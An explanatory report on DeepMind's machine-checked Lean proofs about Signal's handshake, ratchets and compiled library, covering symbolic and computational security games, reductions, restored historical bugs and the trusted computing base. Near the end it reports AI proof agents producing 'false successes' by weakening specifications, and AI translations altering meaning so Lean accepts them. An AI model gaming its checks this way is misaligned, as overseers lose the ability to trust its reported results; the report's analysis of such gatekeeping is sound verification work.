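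DeepMind's team may have chosen a symbolic proof for the quantum attacker for practical reasons. Adding her to a symbolic model takes one rule. A computational proof must cover quantum attacks on every component, including the hash function, and several standard proof techniques fail in that setting.

### What "perfect" leaves out

In a secrecy theorem of this kind, Mallory either derives a message or does not, but real messages are often easier to attack. If Bob can only reply "yes" or "no", Mallory can list the possibilities without a key, and if the encrypted "yes" is longer than the encrypted "no", she can tell which he sent. A proof about terms cannot rule this out, because the term enc(k, m) has no length. Stronger symbolic definitions require that Mallory be unable to distinguish two conversations that differ only in one message. They catch more leaks, but only through clues that someone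 included in the model.

"Perfect" can also mean more than one thing. The wrapped secret in the handshake, for example, can be modelled in two ways that are both perfect in the sense that nobody opens anything without the private key. The first writes it as wrap(p, s), where p is Bob's post-quantum prekey and s is a secret that anybody may choose. This model allows the re-wrapping attack from the earlier analysis of PQXDH, in which Mallory opens a secret with one stolen prekey and wraps it again for another. In the second model, the mechanism computes the secret from p and a random value together. This prevents the attack, because the secret Mallory recovers belongs to one prekey only and can't be reproduced under another. The second model better describes the mechanism Signal uses, but Lean's kernel would accept a correct proof about either.

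The quantum rule is also a simplification. It gives Mallory every elliptic-curve private key at once and no other advantage. A real quantum computer would also make guessing a symmetric key somewhat faster, but not nearly enough to threaten 256-bit keys.

The largest omission is how hard the cryptography is to break. Terms contain no key sizes, so the same symbolic theorem would hold if Signal used 20-bit keys, which a laptop could guess in well under a minute. Terms also can't represent the fact that one scheme has withstood decades of attacks and another only a few years. In Signal's handshake, the elliptic-curve part is older than the post-quantum part, but only the post-quantum part would protect against a future quantum attacker.

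Its difficulty is still under study. On 1 December 2026 AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a running list of AI news, carried a headline that unreleased Claude models from Anthropic had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography. The headline names no scheme, so it is not evidence against the one in Signal's handshake. If someone did find a fast way to open Alice's wrapped secret, an attacker without a quantum computer would still have to get past the Diffie–Hellman values. An attacker with one could compute SK from an old recording, and Lean would still accept the theorem that the attacker cannot derive it.

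## The theorems that bound an attacker's chance of success

An attacker who has stolen nothing can still guess a key. Symbolic models have no rule for a lucky guess, but the computational proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues allow for one. In these proofs, keys and messages are strings of bits, as they are in the binary, and the attacker, Mallory, is any program that finishes within a limited time. Every such program has some chance of success, and a computational theorem sets an upper limit on that chance.

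### Measuring success with a game

Cryptographers define "success" by describing a game between the attacker and a referee. The usual one for encryption has four steps:

1. The referee picks a random key and tosses a coin.
2. Mallory hands over two messages of equal length.
3. The referee encrypts the first message if the coin shows heads and the second if it shows tails, and gives her the ciphertext.
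4. Mallory says which message it contains.

She can be right half the time without looking at the ciphertext, so only success beyond that counts. Her *advantage* is:

advantage = 2 × (probability that she is right) − 1

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. Suppose a cipher reveals the message once in 1,000 uses and otherwise reveals nothing. Mallory is right in that one case and, on average, in half of the other 999, so her probability of being right is 0.5005 and her advantage is 0.001.

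Mallory chooses both messages, so the game covers the conversation in which Bob can only answer "yes" or "no". But the two messages must be equally long, so a theorem based on this game does not rule out a leak through message length.

A messaging protocol needs a larger game, and *7.4. Security properties*, part of the Beneficial AI Foundation's separate Lean project on Signal, defines one for the PQXDH handshake. Mallory may control the network, steal long-term keys and ask for the keys of finished sessions. She then picks one session as her test. The referee shows her either its real key or a random string, and she has to say which. This is a demanding standard for the protocol because even partial knowledge of the key gives Mallory an advantage. If she could work out just the first bit of SK, she would be right three times in four, an advantage of one half.

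Without other rules, the attacker could always win by asking for the key of the test session she picked. The definition therefore has a freshness condition, which rules out any test session whose key her thefts reveal. This condition serves the same purpose as the list of permitted thefts in a symbolic theorem.

The foundation's Lean code declares this property as `opaque`, so a proof can use its name but not the rules of the game behind it. A full security proof needs those rules written out. They presumably make up many of the 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions that *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* reports in DeepMind's work.

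### Turning an attack on the protocol into an attack on a primitive

Nobody can examine every program that Mallory might run, so a computational proof shows how to turn any program that wins the game into one that breaks a cryptographic primitive, such as the key derivation function (KDF). Cryptographers call this construction a reduction. It implies that nobody can win the game unless they can break the primitive.

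Signal's chain of message keys makes a good small example. What follows is a textbook argument and not one of DeepMind's theorems.

Alice starts with a random chain key c1. The KDF turns c1 into c2 and the message key k1, then c2 into c3 and k2, then c3 into c4 and k3. The referee shows Mallory either the three real message keys or three random strings, and she has to say which she was shown. The proof assumes that no program that runs for roughly as long as Mallory is allowed can distinguish the KDF's output on a random secret input from random bits with an advantage above some small number ε.

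Now consider four versions of the game:

- Version 0: the referee computes everything honestly.
- Version 1: the referee replaces c2 and k1 with random bits and computes the rest from them.
- Version 2: the referee also replaces c3 and k2.
- Version 3: the referee also replaces c4 and k3, so all three message keys are random.

Versions 0 and 1 differ in a single output of the KDF. Suppose Mallory could tell them apart with an advantage above ε. Anyone could then use her to break the KDF. Given a string that is either a KDF output or random, they would split it into c2 and k1, compute the rest of the chain, show Mallory the message keys and repeat her answer. They would be right exactly as often as she is, which contradicts the assumption. In version 1, c2 is itself random and secret, so the same argument works between versions 1 and 2, and again between 2 and 3. Adding the three steps gives:

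advantage ≤ ε + ε + ε = 3ε

For a chain of n messages, the bound is nε. If ε is one in a billion and Alice sends 1,000 messages, Mallory's advantage is at most one in a million. In the forward secrecy game, where Mallory also steals c4 after the third message, a similar argument gives a bound of 6ε.

The bound depends on key length, unlike a symbolic theorem. A program that tries 2^80 values of a 256-bit chain key finds the right one with probability 2^−176. If nobody has a better attack, the bound for a chain of about a million messages is around 2^−156. With 20-bit keys, ε is close to 1, and a bound of 3ε is useless because no advantage can exceed 1.

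A reduction also has to be fast, which is easy to overlook in a formal statement. A theorem that for every successful Mallory there exists a program that breaks the KDF is true but useless, because a program with unlimited time can always break the KDF by trying every input. A useful theorem has to specify the program, and someone has to show that it runs about as fast as Mallory. Lean's kernel checks the running time only if the theorem includes a statement about it.

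CryptoVerif, a software tool that Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* presents alongside ProVerif, can do some of this work. It builds machine-checkable proofs in the computational model by rewriting a game step by step, much as in the example.

People who write such proofs by hand make mistakes. A proof for a whole messaging protocol can need dozens of steps, and at each one the author has to check that the freshness condition still excludes the right cases. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, reports that DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in the published reasoning of an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, not in Signal's code. Antipov does not say how serious they were, and a gap may be only a missing step that somebody can supply. Still, fifteen is a lot for an analysis of one of the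 most closely studied protocols in use, and a good reason to have a kernel check the details.

### What the theorems assume about the primitives

Nobody has proved that ε is small for any KDF that Signal could use. Cryptographers believe it because many people have tried to break these functions and failed. A computational theorem makes that belief an explicit assumption. EconoTimes reports that DeepMind's computational results rest on "stated assumptions about cryptographic primitives".

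The press accounts do not list these assumptions, but the protocol's design narrows down what they could be. A proof about Signal against classical attackers would ordinarily assume that:

- computing a Diffie–Hellman secret from two public keys is infeasible
- the KDF's output looks random to anyone who lacks the secret input
- the message cipher hides its contents, and nobody without the key can produce a ciphertext that the recipient accepts
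- nobody can forge Bob's signatures on his prekeys

Security proofs often need a stronger form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption. Beneficial AI Foundation's *7.3. Cryptographic assumptions* includes one called Gap Diffie–Hellman, following the earlier analysis of PQXDH. It assumes that computing the shared secret from pub(a) and pub(b) remains infeasible even with access to an oracle, an imaginary helper that reports whether a proposed solution is correct.

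The reduction requires the oracle. To solve the problem with Mallory's help, a simulator simulates a conversation for her, using pub(a) as Alice's ephemeral key and pub(b) as Bob's signed prekey. In the usual form of the argument, Mallory can recognise SK only if she has fed the correct Diffie–Hellman value to the KDF. The simulator can read all her inputs to the KDF, but there may be millions of them, and without the private keys it needs the oracle to tell which contains the correct value.

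The simulator also has to guess which session Mallory will attack. With 1,000 sessions in the simulation and the problem hidden in one of them, the guess is right one time in 1,000, so the bound on her advantage grows by a factor of about 1,000. For a service with billions of conversations, the factor would be in the billions, although the bound would still be small if ε were small enough.

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* summarises all this by reporting that the proofs assume the building blocks "are sound". A reader could easily take that to mean that the whole result assumes perfect cryptography. Only the symbolic theorems do. The computational theorems assume that the primitives are hard to break, and they relate Mallory's chance against the protocol to her chance against the primitives. If researchers found a somewhat better attack on the elliptic curve, ε would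 rise and the bound would weaken by a calculable amount. (Whether the library's code computes these primitives correctly is a separate matter, and neither set of theorems proves it.)

### The four results about messages

EconoTimes lists computational results for confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, covering PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet against classical attackers. The press accounts do not specify which thefts each theorem permits. Much of this can be worked out from the protocol, because some thefts would make a theorem false.

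For *confidentiality*, the natural game is to have Mallory guess which of two equal-length messages was encrypted as the test message in a running conversation. Even if she steals Alice's and Bob's identity keys after an undisturbed handshake, she still has to guess. She is not allowed to obtain the state from which the test message's key is derived.

The *authenticity* game has no coin flip to guess, so Mallory's advantage is simply the probability that Bob accepts a message as Alice's that Alice never sent. This probability is never zero, because Mallory can always guess. If each message carries a 64-bit authentication code, a random guess passes with probability 2^−64, and an attacker who sends a million forgeries succeeds with probability of about 2^−44, or one in 18 trillion. The theorem must exclude an attacker who holds Alice's current state, since that attacker can write messages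 exactly as Alice would. DeepMind's proofs also assume that Alice and Bob have each other's identity keys from the start, so the proofs do not cover an impostor who supplies a false key at first contact.

In the *forward secrecy* game, Mallory names a message that Bob has already received, then steals the entire state of Alice's or Bob's session. Forward secrecy requires that she still learn nothing about the message. The freshness condition has to require that both devices deleted that message's key before the theft.

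In the game for *post-compromise security*, the attacker steals the state first and attacks a later message. Here she must not interfere at the next key update. In the earlier example, where Mallory copied Alice's state after A3, she can read A4 and B2, so neither can be the test message. A5 can be, if she delivered B2 with Bob's real ratchet key in it. If she substituted her own key, she can compute the key to A5, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that message.

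This condition is substantial. The attacker in these theorems controls the network, so she can always interfere, and someone who can copy a phone's contents may well be able to alter its traffic too. But no stronger theorem could hold for this design, because an attacker with Alice's full state can impersonate her to Bob and take over the conversation.

None of the press accounts gives a bound for any of the four. A theorem may give one as a formula, like 3ε above, or only describe the advantage as "negligible". In cryptography, negligible means that as the key length n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every higher power of n. A formula would be more useful for DeepMind's binary because its key lengths are fixed, and "negligible" by itself gives no number for a 256-bit key.

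### What the results establish about SPQR

According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena*, DeepMind's proof about SPQR shows only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the older Double Ratchet.

This result requires little of SPQR because a KDF combines SPQR's key with one from the Double Ratchet. If Mallory can't tell the Double Ratchet's key from random bits, the KDF has one random secret input, so its output looks random to her even if she chose the other input. The argument would hold even if SPQR published all its secrets.

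DeepMind's theorems do not show that SPQR adds protection. A proof of that would have to make the opposite assumption, that Mallory knows the Double Ratchet's key, and show that SPQR's key remains secret.

### Which properties have which proofs

The table shows which properties each of the two kinds of proof covers. "Not proved" means the reported limits of the work rule out a theorem about that property. "Unknown" means the press accounts neither mention such a theorem nor rule one out.

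| Property | Part of the protocol | Symbolic, classical attacker | Symbolic, quantum attacker | Computational, classical attacker | Computational, quantum attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | PQXDH | Proved | Proved, if she gets the quantum computer after the handshake | Unknown as a separate theorem | Not proved |
| Handshake authentication | PQXDH | Unknown | Not proved | Unknown as a separate theorem | Not proved |
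| Message confidentiality | PQXDH with Triple Ratchet | Unknown | Unknown | Proved | Not proved |
| Message authenticity | PQXDH with Triple Ratchet | Unknown | Unknown | Proved | Not proved |
| Forward secrecy | PQXDH with Triple Ratchet | Unknown | Unknown | Proved | Not proved |
| Post-compromise security | PQXDH with Triple Ratchet | Unknown | Not proved | Proved, if she does not interfere at the next key update | Not proved |
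| Recovery through SPQR alone | SPQR | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |

In the symbolic model, the theorem that proves handshake secrecy against a quantum attacker also covers a classical attacker, who has one fewer rule. DeepMind's team also proved handshake authentication, but the press accounts do not specify in which model. No authentication theorem could hold against an attacker who has a quantum computer during the handshake.

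Other work covers some of the items marked "not proved". The Beneficial AI Foundation's definitions for PQXDH include resistance to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, again following the earlier analysis of the handshake, and Bhargavan describes a formal analysis of SPQR. To apply either result to DeepMind's binary, someone would have to restate it in terms of DeepMind's Lean definitions and then prove that the compiled instructions meet its conditions.

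## Two old bugs put back as a test

A theorem that is true of every program gives no assurance about any particular one. If a mistake in the definitions left Mallory unable to see network traffic, handshake secrecy would hold even for a program that sent SK unencrypted, and Lean's kernel would accept the proof. Careful reading of the definitions may catch such a mistake. Another way is to add a bug to the program and see whether the theorem becomes false. Programmers check ordinary test suites the same way and call it mutation testing.

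DeepMind's team used two bugs that Signal's developers had made and fixed long ago. EconoTimes reports that the team restored the bugs in test binaries, and machine-checked proofs showed that each one violated a symbolic security theorem. The team worked on an isolated copy of the code, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, so neither bug went back into the software people use.

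### The two bugs

Antipov describes each bug in half a sentence. One caused the program to keep an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected. The press accounts don't give dates, version numbers or fixes for either bug, or name the property that each one broke.

Signal's specifications show why session state is easy to get wrong. Bob's program can't trust a message until it decrypts, but the program may have to move the ratchet forward before it can try decrypting it. Under the Double Ratchet specification, the program therefore stores those changes only if decryption succeeds and otherwise discards them. If it stored them too early, an attacker could influence its keys. Antipov's wording could describe this type of bug or another, such as a stored state that lacks a secret it should contain.

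The other description is also ambiguous, because Alice's program can check public keys in more than one way when her phone sets up a new session with Bob, whom she already knows. It verifies the signatures on his prekeys, and it can compare his identity key with the one it stored last time. Skipping the comparison would weaken authentication, whereas Alice would lose part of her forward secrecy if the program didn't verify the signatures.

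Both look like logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A tool that feeds a program random input and waits for a crash would probably miss both Signal bugs, because a program can store the wrong state or accept the wrong key and keep running normally. A formal specification makes the implicit rules explicit, so a prover can check the program against them.

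### Unproved, disproved and discovered

According to the WIRED passage that Schneier quoted, the researchers ran AlphaProof Code on "older versions of Signal", where it identified the known vulnerabilities and showed that the protocol "could not be formally verified". EconoTimes describes restored bugs rather than old releases, and it reports a stronger result.

The toy chain of message keys illustrates the difference. Its forward secrecy theorem holds only if Alice's program deletes c1 after sending A1. Suppose a programmer forgets to include the line that deletes c1.

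If agents worked on this program for a month and found no proof that it is secure, that alone would mean little. The theorem might be false, or the agents might have missed a proof. Lean's kernel can't help decide which, because a failed search produces no proof to check.

The agents might instead prove that the theorem is false, which requires only one run of the program in which the property fails. In this case, Alice sends A1, then Mallory copies the phone, finds c1, computes the message key and reads A1. The kernel can check this argument as strictly as it checks a proof of security. For a real binary, even one run takes work to prove, because the proof has to follow the instructions and show that they leave c1 in memory.

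DeepMind reported this kind of result for both bugs. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* and EconoTimes both report that the team obtained proofs of insecurity. Those proofs imply WIRED's weaker statement, because in a consistent logic nobody can prove a theorem whose negation has a proof. WIRED's statement doesn't imply that proofs of insecurity exist. Since the violated theorems are symbolic, the attacker in these proofs succeeds without guessing a key or breaking a cipher.

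DeepMind's researchers knew about both bugs before the test began, so it did not involve discovering unknown bugs. The press accounts do not report what the agents were given, though WIRED's phrase "correctly identified" suggests that the agents located the bugs by themselves. An agent that knows which lines changed, or that has instructions to prove the program insecure, has a much easier job than one that has to find out whether anything is wrong.

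### Whether the theorems can fail

AI models helped translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and translation can change a statement's meaning. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) collect examples of AI translations into Lean that do not match the original mathematical text. They warn that an AI can easily alter the meaning to produce something Lean will accept. Their subject is mathematics, but a security goal in English is at least as ambiguous as a textbook theorem.

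The restored bugs are good evidence against one form of this problem. A security theorem about a program P usually has this shape:

for every run of P, if the assumptions hold, then the property holds

If the assumptions contradict each other, no run meets them, and the theorem is true of every program whatever it does. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true. The statement that P is insecure is the negation:

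there is a run of P in which the assumptions hold and the property does not

To prove this, the agents must show that some run meets all the assumptions. So if DeepMind's team disproved for the damaged binary the same statement that it had proved for the intact one, the assumptions are consistent, at least for the damaged binary. The property is also one that a programmer's real mistake can break. (Both kinds of proof depend on Lean's kernel, which had a bug of its own until developers fixed it in the summer, as de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains.)

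Restoring a bug in current code is also a cleaner experiment than testing an old release. An old release differs from version 0.105.4 in many places, so a theorem could fail because of an unrelated change. If the team changed nothing else, the two binaries differ only in the bug and its effects on compilation. Symbolic Software's test with swapped identity keys was comparable, though it removed an assumption instead of damaging the program.

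But a theorem can pass this test and still be weaker than it should be. Suppose a secrecy theorem wrongly excluded the case where Mallory steals Bob's signed prekey. A program that accepted forged prekeys might well still violate that theorem, so restoring the bug would not reveal the mistake. The test rules out theorems so weak that even programs with these bugs satisfy them, but someone has to read a theorem, as DeepMind's human experts did, to judge whether it covers every theft it should.

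The published accounts also mention only symbolic theorems. If each bug violated one theorem, the two bugs tested at most two of the ten in this way, and perhaps only one. The four computational results about messages depend on separate definitions, including their freshness conditions. If a freshness condition were so strict that it excluded every message, Mallory could never win the game, and the theorem would give her an advantage of zero even against a program that sent everything unencrypted. Disproving a symbolic theorem would not reveal this error.

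The same kind of experiment could test the computational theorems. The agents would have to construct a fast attacker and prove that it has a large advantage against the damaged binary. If the program published its keys, this claim would be easy to state, but the proof would still have to reason about the machine code.

### How far two bugs go

Both bugs were detected, but "detection" has an unusual meaning for a finished proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a proof rules out every bug that would violate the stated properties. If the definitions and the kernel are right, nobody can complete the proof for a program with such a bug, however well hidden it is.

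Two examples are too few to show how many real security bugs violate those properties. If only half of all past bugs in this code violated the theorems, two bugs picked at random would both do so one time in four. If the share were 22%, it would still happen about one time in 20. The researchers probably did not pick at random, since a team testing its specifications has good reason to choose bugs that the specifications cover. Choosing bugs that way is sensible for such a test, but the result can't be used to estimate a rate.

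A second unknown is how often the agents can turn a violation into a disproof. With a subtler bug, they might get stuck, and the researchers would then have to work out whether the program was wrong or the proof search had failed. This case matters more in practice than the one tested, because nobody knows in advance that a new bug is there.

Better figures would require a larger sample, such as every security fix in libsignal's history that touches the code in the harness. The researchers would have to finalize the specifications before looking at the bugs and count the cases where the agents reached no answer. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best. Its work included a test on historical bugs. The four methods don't need a formal specification, so they can be used on code that DeepMind's theorems don't cover, but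 failing to find a bug doesn't prove that there are none.

### No new vulnerability in the code examined

DeepMind's researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined, according to WIRED. Antipov said those parts totaled about 560 kilobytes of code, or 140,000 processor instructions.

DeepMind's announcement, as Schneier quotes it, describes an audit of the proof in which the agents marked the parts that needed human judgment and the kernel checked the rest. EconoTimes writes that the agents "flagged roughly 1% of the codebase" for closer human review, which a reader could mistake for a list of suspicious places in Signal.

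DeepMind's agents finished the proofs for an unmodified release of the library, so that binary cannot violate the proven properties if the theorems' assumptions hold. For those properties, this is a stronger result than a security audit that finds nothing, because the value of such an audit depends on how thoroughly the auditors searched.

The finding depends on the specifications, however. Signal's design has known limits, such as the attacker who keeps interfering after a theft, and a correct theorem has to exclude them. Someone who gets stuck on a proof can also add an exclusion to make the theorem provable. This is legitimate if the exclusion describes a known limit of the design, but if it hides a new weakness, the project will finish with a valid proof and no reported vulnerability. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an exclusion hid a weakness, and the exclusions they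 mention match limits described in Signal's documents.

Other verification projects did find unknown bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and the work exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Apple's engineers found a missing step in their code for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm. CyberScoop reports that the error would have silently broken digital signatures and that conventional testing would have missed it.

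Signal's clean result is less surprising than it may look beside these, given the earlier verification work on the protocol and on SPQR's code. DeepMind's proofs also take the signature algorithm's behaviour as given, and Apple's bug was inside a signature algorithm. If libsignal's signature code had a similar missing step, DeepMind's agents could have completed every proof without finding it.

The same may apply to the broken forward secrecy that Symbolic Software (2026) reported in hpke-rs. Signal's specifications don't require that library for the handshake or the ratchets, so the harness may never call it.

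Bugs in the apps are even further from what the theorems cover. Aisle's *How One Image Can Break Signal* describes a flaw in the code that the Signal app uses to decode animated images. A malformed picture in the gallery could stop the phone's owner from sharing anything through Signal. Aisle reported it on 8 September 2025, and Signal shipped a fix within a day. The flaw exposed no keys and did not involve the protocol, so all of DeepMind's theorems could have been true despite it.

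## What the theorems take on trust

Even for the code inside the harness, every proof starts from statements that nobody has proved. If one of them is wrong, a theorem can be true in Lean but wrong about the program on a real machine. Computer scientists call the things that have to be right the *trusted computing base*. Chaudhuri and colleagues put the Lean part at about 26,000 lines. Roughly 18,000 define what the program must do and what the attacker may do, and about 8,000 describe the processor's instructions. The trusted base also includes Lean's kernel, the code of the cryptographic functions and some facts about the machine that runs the program.

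### Specifications

A mistake in a specification leaves the proof valid but changes what it proves. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools. While implementing SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, one agent swapped two of four values that had to be hashed in a fixed order. Every proof still passed. The program completed a handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, but failed on the first encrypted packet. The project runs such interoperability tests alongside its proofs because they catch faults that the proofs cannot detect.

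DeepMind's team was less at risk from this kind of mistake because the code came before the specification. libsignal already exchanges messages with other people's devices, so it must feed inputs to the key derivation function in the same order they do. If the Lean specification had swapped DH1 and DH2, the agents could not have proved that the binary meets it, and someone would have had to investigate.

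A wrong description of the attacker is harder to notice because nothing the binary does would contradict it. An expert with limited time would therefore do best to start with the definitions of the attacker, the thefts she may commit, and what counts as success for her.

### The processor model and the kernel

The 8,000 lines about AArch64 can go wrong in a different way. On this processor, register x0 holds 64 bits, and w0 is its lower half. An instruction that writes to w0 also sets the upper half of x0 to zero. If the Lean description left the upper half unchanged, a program that computed a position in w0 and then used x0 as a memory address could use a different address in the description than on the real processor. A proof could then show that a write doesn't touch a stored chain key, even though it overwrites the key on a real device.

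An error this large would probably be noticed, because compiled code relies on the zeroing all the time and would malfunction in the model. The agents would then get stuck trying to prove properties that are true of the real program. The mistakes most likely to go unnoticed concern rare cases that the code almost never reaches, which might also interest an attacker.

People who model AArch64 can write the description by hand or derive it mechanically from Arm's published one, and deriving it leaves less room for mistakes. The Ethereum Foundation treats an existing reference description of RISC-V, another instruction set, as the "ultimate source of truth" in its work on verifying SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The press accounts of DeepMind's project do not report how the team produced its 8,000 lines or whether anyone tested them against a physical processor.

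Trusting these lines still seems better than trusting the Rust compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that the model is smaller than one of a whole source language.

A bug in Lean's kernel could do the most damage. If the kernel accepted a proof of a contradiction, anyone could use it to prove any statement, including both that a binary keeps messages secret and that it doesn't. Lean's developers fixed a bug in the kernel this summer. A person writing a proof is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but a team of agents generating millions of lines with the goal of getting the kernel to accept them has many more chances to. One remedy is to check the same proofs with a second kernel, written independently by other programmers. If only one kernel accepts a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

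Before the kernel checks Lean code, another program, the elaborator, translates it into a much more detailed internal language. The Ethereum Foundation does not count the elaborator as trusted in the strict sense, since a bug there cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction. But the elaborator could mistranslate a definition, and the kernel would then accept a valid proof of a statement nobody intended. Someone who reads only the 26,000 lines relies on the elaborator to translate them correctly.

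### Memory, the operating system, randomness and inputs

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the correctness proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel takes for granted. The list includes about 340 lines of ARM assembly and the hardware, which must work to specification, be free of tampering and stay within its operating conditions. The developers argue that an exhaustive list lets people concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines, and they don't regard the assumptions as defects.

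The press accounts give no comparable list for DeepMind's theorems. But any theorem about a compiled Linux program must assume something about the environment the program runs in.

Proofs usually assume that a value in *memory* stays the same until the program changes it. If another thread or a faulty memory chip could also change it, a proof that nothing overwrites the signature check's answer would be wrong about the real machine, even though it is correct about the model.

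The program depends on the *operating system* whenever it reads input, writes output or requests more memory. The processor then runs Linux's code instead of the program's, so the proof needs a statement of what Linux will do. Such statements are easy to get slightly wrong. When a program requests 1,000 bytes of input, Linux may deliver 600 and leave the rest for later. A proof based on the assumption that all 1,000 always arrive would not cover runs in which fewer arrive and the program treats old data in memory as part of a message. Leip's project faced the same problem, since its proof covers a Linux process on x86 processors from start to finish, including the standard C library.

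*Randomness* matters because the handshake and the ratchets need secrets that Mallory cannot guess. DeepMind's proofs exclude key generation, so they assume good keys. If a faulty generator could produce only about four billion different keys, Mallory could try them all on a laptop. The computational theorems would still be true, because the referee in their games picks keys uniformly at random, but they would not apply to that device.

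Assumptions about *inputs* limit which runs a theorem covers. A proof might cover only messages up to a certain length, or only stored session states that the program itself wrote. Either restriction would be reasonable, but if an app loaded a damaged session from disk or accepted a longer message, the theorem would not guarantee what happened next. Reviewers therefore have to check that each condition holds wherever people use the code.

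### The code of the cryptographic functions

DeepMind's theorems also assume that the machine code for the ciphers, hash functions, signatures and key exchanges computes what it should. That code can be wrong even if the functions are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. For example, a routine that does elliptic curve arithmetic can drop a carry for one input in a billion. Usually the only result would be a message that fails to decrypt, but an attacker who can choose the inputs may learn something about a private key from the wrong answers.

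When the binary calls the signature routine, a proof about the machine code must assume that the routine computes the right answer, eventually returns, restores the registers that the caller is still using and leaves the rest of memory unchanged. A hash function that wrote one byte past the end of its buffer could corrupt a stored key even while returning the right hash. A proof that assumes the hash function's specification does not check the function's own instructions, so it would miss this error.

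Several other projects have proved similar code correct, though not the same code as in DeepMind's binary. The project closest to Signal covers curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for arithmetic on the elliptic curve that Signal uses. The Beneficial AI Foundation translates the library's source into Lean with Aeneas and proves that the functions meet mathematical specifications. The translation also represents crashes and endless loops, so a proof can rule them out. As with other Aeneas proofs, the result depends on the translation and the compiler being correct. Signal's developers have built libsignal with their own copy of the library, so the proofs apply to libsignal only as far as that copy matches the verified source.

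Two of the source-level proof projects described earlier, the Aeneas team's work on ML-KEM and Microsoft's on SymCrypt, cover ML-KEM or similar algorithms. Microsoft turns each published standard into a formal specification, derives a model from the Rust code and proves that the two match. But Signal's developers built SPQR with ML-KEM from libcrux, a library by Cryspen, so neither project's proofs can rule out a mistake in SPQR's ML-KEM code.

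Verified Garbage is the closest in method because its Lean proofs are about ARM64 assembly, with no compiler in between. Its developers set out to cover every algorithm in pyca/cryptography, a popular Python library. These include SHA-3, a family of hash functions that ML-KEM uses internally, and X25519, the Diffie–Hellman function in Signal's handshake. The proofs also show that each routine is constant-time, meaning its running time does not depend on secret data. Language models wrote all of Verified Garbage, which its developers announced on 28 November 2026, more than two weeks after DeepMind's release. None of its code is in the binary that DeepMind checked.

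In principle, someone could replace an assumption in DeepMind's development with a theorem of this sort. The proof would have to cover the exact instructions in the harness, use the same description of AArch64, and have a specification equivalent to the one DeepMind's proofs assume. Different teams may specify X25519 in very different ways, and showing that two specifications agree would itself take a proof. Signal Shot may instead replace such assumptions with proofs about source code. Its plan, in slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation, includes verifying functions in Signal's own cryptography code and in spqr before connecting them to the protocol models.

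### Who wrote and who checked each part

People and AI models had different jobs in DeepMind's project. The table sets out what the published accounts report.

| Part | Size | Written by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications and definitions | About 18,000 lines | AI models working with researchers | Human experts |
| Description of AArch64 | About 8,000 lines | Press accounts don't say | Press accounts don't say |
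| Proofs | About 6.5 million lines | Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model | Lean's kernel |
| Code of the cryptographic functions | Press accounts don't say | Developers of libsignal and the libraries it uses | Nobody in this project |

In its announcement, as quoted by Schneier, DeepMind mentions human experts "reviewing every one" of the specifications. That sentence is about the translation of Signal's security goals, so it leaves open whether the same experts also checked the instruction set line by line, which would be more tedious and need different expertise.

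Separating the specification from the proof only helps if the agents can't change the specification. Otherwise, an agent stuck on a hard theorem can make the theorem easier. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if the kernel checks it against the specification that people approved, and they devote part of their paper to what they call gatekeeping. The developers of CryptoProver, the system that verified two existing Rust libraries, ran into this problem. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* reports "false successes" during the work and says the team responded by relying on automatic gates that reject any change that weakens the claim, adds to the trusted base or breaks another module. The paper also warns that the gates stop only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to write a gate for.

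The best-known figure on human review is the 1% of the "codebase" that the agents flagged for a second look, but neither DeepMind's quoted sentence nor the EconoTimes summary defines "codebase". The 1% would be 65,000 lines if the codebase is the 6.5 million lines of proof, or 260 lines if it is only the trusted part. The larger reading fits the quotation better, because the quotation describes an audit of "the proof". That would be two and a half times the size of the whole trusted part, enough for the reviewers to have read all the definitions and much more.

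On either reading, the flags are convenient but aren't a safeguard. The kernel checks the proofs whether or not an agent flags them. People shouldn't rely on the flags to catch errors in the definitions, since a model that misunderstood a security goal while helping to write it down could easily miss the same error when checking it. DeepMind's experts reviewed every specification, so the theorems don't depend on the agents having flagged the right ones.

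Public counts of the proof's length also differ. The count is over three million lines in the page description for Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement (the short text that a search engine may show), over six million in the announcement itself, as quoted by Schneier, and about 6.5 million in the paper. None of the press accounts explains the lowest figure, which may come from an earlier draft or leave out some of the files. The difference doesn't affect the theorems, because a proof's length has no bearing on whether the kernel accepts it.

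### Proofs that nobody reads

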